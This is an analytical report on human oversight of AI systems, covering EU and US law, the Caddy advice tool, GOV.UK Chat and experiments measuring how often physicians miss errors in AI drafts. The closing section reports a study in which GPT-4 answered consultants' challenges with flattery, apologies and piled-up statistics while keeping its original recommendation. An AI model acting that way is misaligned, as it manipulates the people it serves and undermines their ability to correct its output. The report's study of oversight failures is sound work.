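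Finally, they must be able to intervene or stop the system, with a stop button or something similar that halts it in a safe state. A drafting tool can safely stop with a blank reply box, but an agent halfway through updating a thousand records has no obvious safe state unless its designers have planned for one.

Article 14 also bars deployers of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks make sense because a second reviewer adds little when both miss the same faults. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider the double check disproportionate.

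### What the deployer owes the reviewer

A provider can supply all five abilities to a deployer whose staff never use them. Article 26 therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). It does not specify a minimum time per case, a maximum caseload or a qualification. Time to read the file might count as "necessary support", but an authority or court would have to decide that. Deployers are also free to organise their own resources. The Omnibus directs the Commission to publish guidelines on applying both articles, which could settle some of these questions.

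The other duties in Article 26 are easier to check. Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities. They must keep the system logs they control for at least six months. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system on them. Deployers that use an Annex III system in decisions about people must tell those people about the system.

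Article 4 already applies to every deployer, whatever the risk. It originally obliged providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but since the Omnibus they need only take measures to support its development. Groningen's mandatory course would presumably qualify, even if it does not improve clinicians' reviews.

### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The refusal of a loan is a typical case, and the regulation's preamble also mentions online recruitment without human intervention. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract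 and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a decision in which a person is really involved falls outside it, though the rest of the GDPR still applies. This gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. In guidelines finalised in 2018, the European data protection authorities warned that organisations cannot avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement. Oversight has to be meaningful, so the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

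In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to grant credit. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells LLM scores of job applicants to employers who rarely depart from them. Britain has since adopted "meaningful human involvement" as its statutory test, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

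In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations planning oversight under the AI Act take cues from the GDPR. That is sensible advice about what a reviewer needs, but review has different legal effects under the two laws. Genuine human review can take a hiring decision out of the scope of Article 22 of the GDPR. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, a hiring tool remains high-risk even with a reviewer, and having one is among the law's requirements.

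### Dismissal, insurance and therapy

Some laws require a human decision in specific kinds of cases. California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* reproduces the enacted text, which bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employee must receive written notice that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated its output, and can ask for a description of the data used.

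The corroboration can be weak, because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output rather than personnel files or witness interviews. If a faulty scanner makes a warehouse worker look slow, a reviewer who checks the score against the scanner's records will confirm it, while one who asks the supervisor may learn about the fault. An earlier version of the bill required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation", according to the California Legislature's *SB 947* analysis, which would have made this mistake less likely. The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* observes that the law also leaves "primarily relies" undefined. An employer that treats the output as one factor among several does not have to corroborate it or give notice.

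The rule on proof makes that loophole riskier to use. If someone shows in a legal proceeding that an employer used such a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. CalMatters' *SB 947* records that earlier versions would have let workers sue for damages themselves, but the legislature removed that right. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, a small sum for a large employer, although courts can add punitive damages and legal fees.

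SB 947 covers systems that issue "simplified output" such as a score, classification or recommendation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) analysis describes these systems as typically predictive. The definition seems to cover an LLM that recommends dismissal. It may not cover one that summarises a personnel file without recommending anything, though a summary that leaves out the worker's explanation could influence the manager just as much. The law also does not cover hiring. In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill that did, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. He objected to its "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", as Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*.

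California's rule for health insurers, SB 1120 of 2024, is stricter about who decides. An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, in whole or in part. Only a licensed physician or other health professional competent in the clinical issue may make that determination, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. SB 947 largely leaves the choice of reviewer and material to the employer. SB 1120 doesn't specify how long the physician must spend, so an insurer could still formally comply while reviewing cases very quickly.

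Under a 2025 Illinois law, a licensed therapist may use AI for scheduling, notes and similar support, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make therapeutic decisions on its own. The therapist must review and approve any AI-generated treatment plan, and a violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Requiring approval for written plans but prohibiting live therapeutic conversation seems reasonable, because a therapist can correct a plan before it affects anyone, but cannot take back something a chatbot has already told a client in distress.

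California added two more rules of this kind in September 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that the other bars lawyers from handing core work wholly to AI. Courts already impose sanctions for unchecked filings.

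In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 set minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them, train operators to interpret and act on the output, and provide suitable human oversight. People affected should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Appeals are useful because the person affected may know about an error that no internal reviewer could see. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular use.

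### Evidence for the five abilities: screening job applicants

Suppose a bank builds a tool that uses another company's LLM to screen job applicants. The tool extracts the contents of each CV, compares them with the job description, scores the applicant and produces a shortlist from which recruiters choose. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, including staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, examine a similar case in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). They turn Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's documentation annex into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for such a tool. One question on Article 14 is what information and interpretability tools help overseers understand the output. Across the whole checklist, possible evidence includes prompt templates, logs, alerts for unusual patterns and ablation tests, which remove one item from a CV to see how the score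 changes.

Documents of this kind can show that the provider has made an ability available to recruiters, but only evidence about the recruiters can show that they have it. An inspector could reasonably ask for both kinds of evidence.

| Ability | Evidence from the tool | Evidence from the recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Understand limits | Error rates by language, CV format and type of job | They can identify CVs that the tool is likely to misjudge |
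| Stay aware of automation bias | Warnings and training material | Their hit rate on seeded, wrongly scored applications |
| Interpret | Definition of the score; ablation tests | They can tell which parts of a CV moved the score |
| Override | A control that changes an applicant's rank and logs the reason | Overrides that took effect without harming the recruiter's targets or appraisal |
| Stop | A switch back to manual screening | A drill in which they stopped the tool and lost no applications |

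This evidence can miss applicants whom the tool wrongly left off the shortlist. If 1,000 people apply and recruiters see only the top 50, they can override bad inclusions, but they never open the other 950 applications to find bad exclusions. A sampling audit would help. Suppose an experienced recruiter reads 100 of the 950 at random, without seeing the scores, and finds four that belonged on the shortlist. The best estimate is that the tool wrongly excluded 38 people, with a 95% range of roughly 10 to 94. Although this estimate is imprecise, the bank would learn much more about its oversight from it than from the override rate within the shortlist.

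The bank may also struggle to obtain evidence about the LLM itself. Punzi and colleagues point out that the Act gives companies building on someone else's model only high-level documentation, while the fuller technical file goes to the authorities. A voluntary code of practice leaves most of the missing information undisclosed. Under the Act, written agreements are supposed to supply it, but the bank may have little bargaining power, and it remains legally responsible for the finished system. It can still run ablation tests on a closed model by changing the CVs and recording the scores. For recruiters, these tests may be more useful than technical data about the model's internals, although the bank would have to repeat them after every model update. Punzi and colleagues leave testing the toolkit empirically to future work, so a complete set of answers is not yet evidence of good review.

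### Do the mandates protect anyone?

The main objection is that required oversight legitimises weak systems, as Green claims, and leaves the nearest human to absorb the blame, as Elish claims. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies Green's proposal for institutional justification and public approval to the Act. McClune (2026) argues in *AI’s human in the loop means you* that the Act requires someone who can override the system, but AI systems penalise that person because the model's output determines what counts as normal correction and the user may have to start over. McClune adds that nobody explains how to comply with the rule or enforce it.

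Breaches of the provider's and deployer's duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies, so the claim about enforcement goes too far. These duties also fall on organisations, which weakens the objection about blame. If a bank gives a recruiter 400 applications to check in an afternoon and no authority to change the ranking, regulators have grounds under Article 26 to act against the bank. Without a legal duty, the recruiter might have only a job description to cite. SB 947 also weakens the objection, because it makes the employer prove its case.

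The Act also answers part of Green's objection about weak systems. It requires oversight in addition to risk management, data governance, accuracy and the other safeguards that *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists, and Article 14 directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain after them. A provider cannot lawfully sell an inaccurate high-risk system on the promise that someone will catch its mistakes. The Act does not clearly require evidence that reviewers can catch those mistakes, as Green would. An authority could interpret "effectively overseen" in Article 14 as requiring measurements of the share of errors that reviewers catch. If it accepts a training certificate and an override button instead, a provider could meet the oversight requirement with reviewers who miss most errors.

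## How organisations arrange review: field studies and published procedures

The laws largely leave organisations to decide who reviews an output, how long that person gets and what happens to doubtful cases. Ozturk and Hartzel (2026), in *Beyond the Principle*, examined how eight organisations, some in regulated fields and some not, oversee generative AI. They treat human-in-the-loop oversight as a way of dividing decision rights, accountability and chances to intervene. They found three recurring arrangements.

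### Where organisations put the reviewer

Ozturk and Hartzel use the term "AI Recommendation" for an arrangement in which the person who uses the output also verifies it. This arrangement suits Minute, a UK government tool that summarises recorded meetings for staff at 22 councils. A social worker who attended the meeting can check the summary against their own memory of it, which few reviewers can do.

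In "AI-Supported Work", people do the core work and the AI contributes at set checkpoints. This suits a system that is good at noticing problems but poor at solving them. *Building better frontline services*, a UK government page about its AI tools, describes Medguard, a research project that tested an AI system for medication safety on 277 cases that experts had reviewed. The system detected every known prescribing problem, with false alarms in 17% of patients, but it both identified all the relevant issues and recommended the right actions in only 46.9% of cases. A pharmacist could reasonably use such a system as a prompt to recheck a case, but would be unwise to start from its recommendations. The team had hoped to build a support tool for pharmacists but found that the available data made this unworkable.

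In "AI-Led Workflows", the AI carries out a sequence of steps while people supervise at gates and handle exceptions. A claims system might read a form, check the policy and draft a decision, and stop for a person only before payment or when a document is missing. In IT Brew's *What makes a good human in the loop?*, Aron Lindberg, who teaches information systems at the Stevens Institute of Technology, calls it a bit "pro forma" to place a person only at the end of a heavily automated process. He says the designers automate as much as possible without thinking about what people are good at, which is much the same complaint Bainbridge made about industrial plants. Lindberg contrasts this with chip design, where algorithms generate alternatives and an engineer weighs heat and time to market as the work proceeds.

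Ozturk and Hartzel link six characteristics of a task to the arrangement that organisations consider workable for it, and argue that uniform oversight fails because tasks differ in these characteristics. The argument is plausible and gives compliance departments grounds to resist a blanket rule that "a human reviews all AI output". But a qualitative study of eight organisations cannot show how common each arrangement is, and this one relies on the organisations' own judgement of what is workable. Staff can explain why they put a review gate where they did, and they know when it causes delays, but they usually do not know how many errors it misses, so an arrangement that everyone finds workable may catch only a small share of them.

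### Caddy: a supervisor between the model and the adviser

Citizens Advice is a network of charities that helps people in England and Wales with benefits, debt, housing and similar problems. It advised 2.8 million people in 2024. Traditionally, a trainee adviser with a complex case messaged a supervisor, who identified the legal issues and suggested what to do. According to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, clients waited longer because demand grew and experienced supervisors were in short supply. The local organisation for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford therefore built Caddy, an LLM tool that drafts the supervisor's answer, and developed it further with the UK government's Incubator for AI. UKAuthority's *i.AI and Citizens Advice develop AI assistant* describes its introduction at two centres in Greater Manchester.

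An adviser types a question into the office's existing chat software. Caddy searches GOV.UK, the government's website, and Citizens Advice's own guidance, and passes the relevant material to an LLM (Anthropic's Claude in March 2025), which drafts an answer with links. The draft goes to a supervisor, who can edit it, add context, and approve or reject it with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The adviser then explains the approved answer to the client, who never deals with Caddy directly. If the supervisor rejects the draft, the adviser sees only the supervisor's comments, according to *Introducing Caddy*, the tool's user guide.

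Hiding the draft from the adviser until a supervisor approves it is a good design choice. An adviser who had read a confident wrong answer might remember it after the supervisor rejected it, or pass it on while waiting. If the supervisor is busy, the system holds the answer instead of releasing it by default.

The arrangement has a weak point, because the supervisor sees the adviser's question but has not spoken to the client. If the adviser forgot to mention that the client lives with a partner, the supervisor may approve an answer that fits the question as asked but not the client's situation. The adviser may not know that the partner matters, and now has an answer approved by a more experienced colleague. In the pilot, vague or incomplete questions led to worse answers.

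The Caddy pilot ran for four to six weeks in six local offices. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports results from more than 1,000 calls. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as those in a control group to say they were confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. Supervisors could pass on 80% of Caddy's answers without revision, usually within four minutes. Stanford Law School gives the earlier response time as ten minutes.

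### What an 80% approval rate means

Stanford Law School equates the 80% with accuracy, writing that Caddy gave correct answers eight times out of ten. That would follow only if supervisors caught every fault and never changed a sound draft. Let p be the share of drafts that are faulty, h the hit rate and a the share of sound drafts that supervisors revise or reject anyway. The share that they revise or reject is then

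ph + (1 − p)a = 0.2, so p = (0.2 − a) / (h − a).

The table shows what the same approval rate would imply under different assumptions about the supervisors. The values of h and a are illustrative because the trial's published results include neither.

| Hit rate (h) | Sound drafts changed (a) | Faulty drafts before review | Faulty answers among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 14% | 4% |
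| 80% | 0% | 25% | 6% |
| One third | 10% | 43% | 36% |
| One third | 0% | 60% | 50% |

The bottom rows are probably too pessimistic for experienced supervisors who deal with these questions every day, but an 80% approval rate is compatible with both very good and very poor advice. Seeding errors or having specialists audit a sample would narrow that range considerably. The trial's confidence figures do not narrow it, because an adviser would probably also feel confident in a wrong answer that a supervisor had approved.

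Such results also tend to sound better as people repeat them, so organisations can describe their own systems too favourably without inventing anything. The original finding was that advisers were more likely to *say* they could resolve a client's issues, but *Caddy*, a government case study of the tool, reports that they were more likely to resolve them. The "90% approval rating" that *Building better frontline services* gives Caddy is the advisers' opinion of the tool, though readers could easily take it for an improvement on the 80%, which came from supervisors' decisions about individual answers.

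### What makes a check substantive

*LAAF* contrasts ceremonial review with substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence, uncertainty and reasoning behind an output. To do this, reviewers need evidence, information about uncertainty, citations and clear criteria. A flow chart with a box marked "supervisor approves" does not show which kind of review takes place.

The choice of reviewer matters most. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026), a digital agency's account of its work with the UK's Department for Education, advises that users of an AI agent must be able to recognise inaccurate answers. It also warns that agents save no time on simple queries that staff can answer from memory. An agent is therefore useful for a fairly narrow range of questions, where the reviewer would need time to produce the answer but can still tell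 when it is wrong. Caddy's supervisors are often in this position, but a trainee working alone or a member of the public often would not be.

Reviewers also need to see more than the draft. Macleod and Austin study Caddy in *Seeing the System*; Austin also works for the Citizens Advice organisation that developed it. They argue that review is meaningful only if the reviewer can see the sources and their dates, understands the system's limits, and has the power to reject an answer or escalate a doubtful one. Dates matter in welfare advice because an answer based on last year's benefit rates can cite a genuine official page and still be wrong. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend showing the exact passages that a system used, separating evidence from inference, and displaying sources that conflict. They warn that citations can make a conclusion look authoritative even when the cited passage does not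 support it. This is hard to notice when a citation links to a long page, because the supervisor first has to find the relevant paragraph.

In the Caddy trial, the four minutes covered drafting, review and return, so a supervisor typically spent less than that on a question. This may be enough for someone who already knows the rules. But if each review takes three minutes, ten advisers who each ask two questions an hour will fill all of one supervisor's time, leaving none for the difficult cases that need a conversation. Some advisers in the pilot complained about waiting for approval.

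In LAAF, an escalation rule specifies a trigger, a named person and a response time. The trigger may be a reviewer's doubt, a calculation, or a subject, such as any question about deportation. In LAAF's worked example of a calculation, software puts the same clinical question to a model ten times and groups the answers by meaning. If the answers split into groups of seven, two and one, the spread suggests uncertainty in the model's answer. Alternatively, the software can score an answer by the share of its claims that a clinical guideline supports. If the guideline supports three of four claims, the answer scores 0.75, and with a threshold of 0.85 the software sends it to a person.

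Each method can miss errors. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times will look certain, and comparison with a guideline works only if the guideline covers the question. LAAF treats the choice of threshold as a matter of accountability and says the organisation should record its reasons. This is sensible because a developer may otherwise choose the threshold while trying to shorten the queue.

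*Introducing Caddy* describes a tool whose supervisors can approve or reject answers and add or remove users. A supervisor can therefore take the tool away from a particular adviser, which is control of use, but stopping it for a whole office when many answers are wrong is a separate power. Organisations need to give that power to someone who is available during working hours, and they should check whether anyone has ever used it. LAAF notes that a governance committee may exist and meet without any record of it changing a decision about a system.

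If a client later challenges the advice, somebody has to reconstruct what happened. Macleod and Austin would record the query, the sources the software retrieved, the prompt and model, what the adviser saw or edited, whether anyone requested supervision, and whether the problem led to a repair. The supervisor's edited version is worth keeping beside the original draft because the differences show what the supervisor thought was wrong. Kasneci and Kasneci would go further by having reviewers in high-stakes work justify their decisions in their own words. This would make it harder to approve without reading, but it would take up much of a three-minute review, so an organisation might require it only for rejections and serious cases.

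Corrections are useful to developers only if they show what to fix. In the Caddy pilot, some answers were poor because the two permitted websites did not cover specialised welfare or debt questions, and others because advisers' questions were vague. The team considered adding sources to fix the first problem, and training advisers and letting Caddy ask follow-up questions to fix the second. A thumbs down alone would not have shown which problem had occurred. In *Building Caddy* (2025), published by the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations, Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice also describes a dashboard that records advisers' queries by subject and reveals gaps in their knowledge. The dashboard could guide training, although advisers may ask fewer questions if they come to see it as an appraisal.

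### Checking the system instead of each answer

Some published procedures describe a human check that could not have covered every output. The UK government used a tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes. According to the government's announcement, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. That is less than 1.6 seconds per response, which is too short to read one, so the experts must have checked the themes or a sample.

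Partial checking is quite reasonable for this task, because the purpose was to find out which themes people raised, and a few responses under the wrong heading barely affect that result. The experts can also correct a badly defined theme once for all the responses in it. Partial checking is much weaker at finding a single important response, such as one from an engineer who reports a specific danger, because a random sample will probably miss it. An organisation that cares about such cases needs a separate search for them.

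GOV.UK Chat, the government's assistant for questions about public services, answers the public directly, with no adviser or supervisor in between. Subject experts and automated tools assess its answers to measure and improve the system. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. The Government Digital Service then released the assistant in its app on 26 March 2026 without publicity, so that staff could watch how people used it. Hargrove (2026), in *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, reports that more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions by the official launch on 14 May, and that performance matched the earlier pilot. If 90% accuracy held for those questions, about 1,500 answers were inaccurate in some way.

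Checking every answer during those seven weeks would have taken about 20 hours of staff time a day, at roughly 300 questions a day and four minutes each. The service could perhaps have found the staff, but people would have waited for replies, day and night, and the cost would have grown with every new user. Quiet release limited how many people were exposed to early faults without delaying anyone's answer. The assistant links to the official guidance and tells users when to check it, which passes part of the review to them. Many will manage this for a question about driving licences, but people with a complicated benefits claim are more likely to need advice because they find the guidance hard to apply.

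GOV.UK Chat's 90% comes from experts who scored its answers for accuracy with the help of software, while Caddy's 80% comes from supervisors who decided whether to pass drafts on unchanged. The two systems also receive different questions, so the figures do not show that Caddy needed a supervisor more. The difference in review arrangements has more to do with what each organisation promises. Citizens Advice set itself the rule that clients always speak to a human.

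### Withdrawing review in stages

Citizens Advice also required a supervisor to review every AI answer at first. When someone asked whether the money would be better spent on training, Pearson defended the supervisor's role as a crucial safeguard, but added that the team planned to automate answers that were consistently correct. Advisers in the pilot wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and the team began to explore letting experienced advisers do so.

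The published accounts leave unclear how far the change has gone. Caddy now supports more than 40 local offices, with over 70 on the waiting list, and a September 2026 copy of *Building better frontline services* describes responses going to human checks "when needed". Macleod and Austin write that supervisors "review exceptions" and advisers authorise outputs. *Caddy* says that advisers and supervisors always review the content, but it puts the tool in only six offices, so it may be an older account. Most likely, some offices have moved from reviewing every response to reviewing selected cases. If so, the trial's results describe a stricter arrangement than many advisers now use, and the rule that decides when a check is "needed" has become the most important part of the system, but none of these accounts explains it.

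Universal review makes most sense for a new system, when nobody yet knows what kinds of errors it makes, and for work where one error can make someone lose their home or their right to stay in the country. It requires enough qualified reviewers to keep up. Professional rules sometimes require it too. Pearson explains that Caddy fits the accreditation scheme for immigration advice because a supervisor within the accredited organisation validates each response, so an office that dropped this check would need another way to satisfy the scheme. Under universal review, every decision also adds to a record of the questions the system handles badly.

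That record can later help an organisation decide which cases to flag. Reviewing flagged cases suits large volumes of fairly similar work in which the dangerous cases have recognisable features. Kasneci and Kasneci propose automating low-risk actions, requiring a person to explicitly confirm medium-risk ones and requiring independent verification for high-risk ones. It is difficult to judge the risk before anyone has examined the case. A question about a missed rent payment can look routine even when the client has an eviction hearing on Friday. If trainee advisers choose which answers need a supervisor, the system depends on the people least able to recognise a complex case. Fixed triggers and an audit of the unflagged answers both help.

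Letting experienced advisers approve their own answers also relieves supervisors, but it replaces Caddy's review by a second person with verification by the user. The adviser has spoken to the client and may notice that an answer doesn't fit when a supervisor might not. But the adviser also wrote the question, so they are likely to miss any misunderstanding in it. Citizens Advice could keep some independent review by sending supervisors a random sample of the self-approved answers.

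In a staged withdrawal, people check everything at first, and the organisation removes the check once the results are good enough. In Utah's pilot with Doctronic, an AI service that renews prescriptions, physicians check an initial batch before the system acts alone. Renewals suit this approach better than most medical decisions because a clinician has already chosen the drug, although the patient's condition may have changed since.

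An initial batch of checks provides limited reassurance. By the rule of three, 250 outputs without a fault would still be compatible with a fault rate of 1.2%. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 fault-free outputs. The organisation also needs separate counts for different kinds of case. A welfare tool might pass its first 300 checks mainly on simple benefit questions and then answer immigration questions that nobody has tested. With ten subject areas, a bound of 1% in each would require about 3,000 fault-free checks in total, several times the number of answers that supervisors passed without revision in the Caddy trial.

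Citizens Advice also plans to build a bank of "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without a supervisor and that might eventually support a chatbot for clients. Reusing answers greatly reduces the review time per use. If a specialist spends an hour on an answer that advisers use 200 times, that is 18 seconds per use. Answers can still go out of date, so each one needs an expiry date or an owner who watches for changes in the law. Even if every answer is accurate, the software can match a client's question to the wrong one, so the matching needs its own tests.

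An organisation that stops reviewing outputs loses the information that would show whether stopping was a mistake. Before it stops, it should therefore decide how many outputs to keep sampling and what fault rate will make it resume review. It also has to keep enough reviewers in practice to do so. If the model, the prompt or the sources change, it should repeat the initial checks for the affected cases, because the earlier results came from a different system.

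## Experiments on how often reviewers miss errors

An experiment can measure the hit rate, which Caddy's published results don't include. The experiments with LLM text are small, and their participants' tasks range from editing a reply to a patient to choosing between two answers on an unfamiliar subject.

### Four faulty drafts

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., npj Digital Medicine, 2025) reports a simulation that is the closest experiment to the reply tools in Groningen and San Diego. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area read 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft reply, and edited the drafts before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors.

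Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts with errors. One misspelt a drug's name, another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third failed to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth made only general remarks about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with typical signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. A physician could see the misspelt drug name in the draft itself, but could notice that the fourth draft had left out the danger to the child only by working out the diagnosis from the patient's message.

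In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and only five dealt with the child's ketoacidosis. The earlier calculations of how many faults remain after review use the resulting detection rate of about one third.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent a given faulty draft without changing a word. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 failed to deal adequately with each error. So for each faulty draft, between four and eight physicians edited it but left the error in. A hospital that counts edited drafts as properly reviewed would have counted all of these drafts.

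The estimate is rough because it comes from only 20 physicians and four errors. If the 80 decisions were independent, the 95% range for the hit rate would be about 23% to 44%. The true range is wider, because each physician made four of the decisions and the errors were only four of the many that a model can make. The results are also too sparse to rank the errors by difficulty, since the gap between 13 misses and 15 is only two people. The often-repeated finding that all but one physician sent at least one faulty reply adds little information beyond the hit rate, because even a reviewer who caught 80% of errors would miss at least one of four 59% of the time.

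After the task, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Only one physician had corrected all four errors, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had sent at least one with an uncorrected error. Some may have meant that the drafts are safe when a physician checks them, but the experiment undermines that assumption. Reviewers' confidence in a tool, which organisations tend to report, is poor evidence that they catch its mistakes.

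Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' vigilance may have fallen because most of the drafts were sound. This fits older research on automation, but the simulation couldn't test it because everyone saw the same mix of 14 sound drafts and four faulty ones. Everyone also worked from drafts, so the study doesn't show how many of these physicians would have missed the blood clot in a reply they wrote themselves. The draft about stomach viruses may have led them away from the right diagnosis, or they may have been reading too fast to make it even without a draft.

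### Wrong advice to trained physicians

Training is a common response to results like these, and EU law calls for deployers to provide it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied physicians who had already completed 20 hours of training. According to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the training covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. The trial took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025.

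NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes an experiment in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and were free to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in then scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with the faulty suggestions scored 14.0 percentage points lower.

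Both groups had the same training, cases and access to ChatGPT, so the errors caused the difference between them, unless it arose by chance. This is stronger evidence that bad output changes physicians' conclusions than Biro and colleagues provide. About 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, the difference between the two groups' ChatGPT users was about 20 points.

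The trial does not show that the physicians would have done better without AI. The *Trust or Verify?* registry entry gives the aim as measuring automation bias, and the protocol treats a larger gap between the groups as a sign of stronger bias. But the gap has two parts. Suppose that a sound suggestion adds g points to the score on a case, compared with having no AI, and that a faulty one takes away l points. The two groups differ in half of the cases, so if the score averages all six,

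(g + l) / 2 = 14, and g + l = 28.

The result determines the sum of g and l but not their individual values. All the values in this table are consistent with that sum.

| Gain from a sound suggestion (g) | Loss from a faulty one (l) | Group with faulty advice, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 28 points | 0 | 14 points better |
| 20 points | 8 points | 6 points better |
| 14 points | 14 points | No difference |
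| 8 points | 20 points | 6 points worse |

In the top row, the physicians recognised and ignored every error. They scored lower than the other group only because they had no useful help with three cases, and it would be odd to call that automation bias. In the bottom row, the errors badly misled them. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but locating it requires a group that works without the model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial designed with such a group, comparing physicians who used an LLM with physicians who used conventional resources.

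By the same arithmetic, if a share q of suggestions is faulty, the average effect of having the AI is (1 − q)g − ql, which equals g − 28q. For the AI to help on average, a sound suggestion must add more than 14 points if half of the suggestions are faulty, but only about 0.6 of a point if 2% are. This assumes that physicians respond to rare errors as they did to the frequent ones in the trial. If they check less when errors are rare, l grows and sound suggestions must add more to make up for it. Even when the average effect is positive, wrong suggestions can seriously harm a few patients.

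The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of training made the physicians better at resisting errors. It does show that physicians who complete such a course can still do noticeably worse when the advice is wrong. Qazi and colleagues have since tested whether a warning signal reduces this effect.

### Asking the model to justify its answer

People who use a chatbot can also question it about its answer. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Randazzo, Joshi, Kellogg and colleagues, examines what happens when they do. Walsh describes the study in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, written for the MIT Sloan School of Management, where Kellogg is a professor. Seventy-two consultants at the Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. They worked from financial data and interview notes,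 and the researchers deliberately chose a task beyond GPT-4's abilities, according to State of AI, a consultant's website.

The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and replies. They looked for places where a consultant checked a fact, pointed out an inconsistency or disagreed, and then classified what GPT-4 wrote in response. They identified 14 tactics and grouped them under Aristotle's three means of persuasion. Ethos, or credibility, included conspicuous displays of calculation and apologies that treated an error as minor. Logos, or logic, included comparisons and precise-looking figures that supported the original conclusion. Pathos, or emotion, included praise for the user's judgement and the use of "we", as if the user and GPT-4 were partners.

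When a consultant first challenged a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it. If the consultant persisted, the replies contained apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. Further challenges brought a wider mixture of all three kinds of appeal. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". *Validating LLM Output?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, warns that large amounts of unrequested analysis could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

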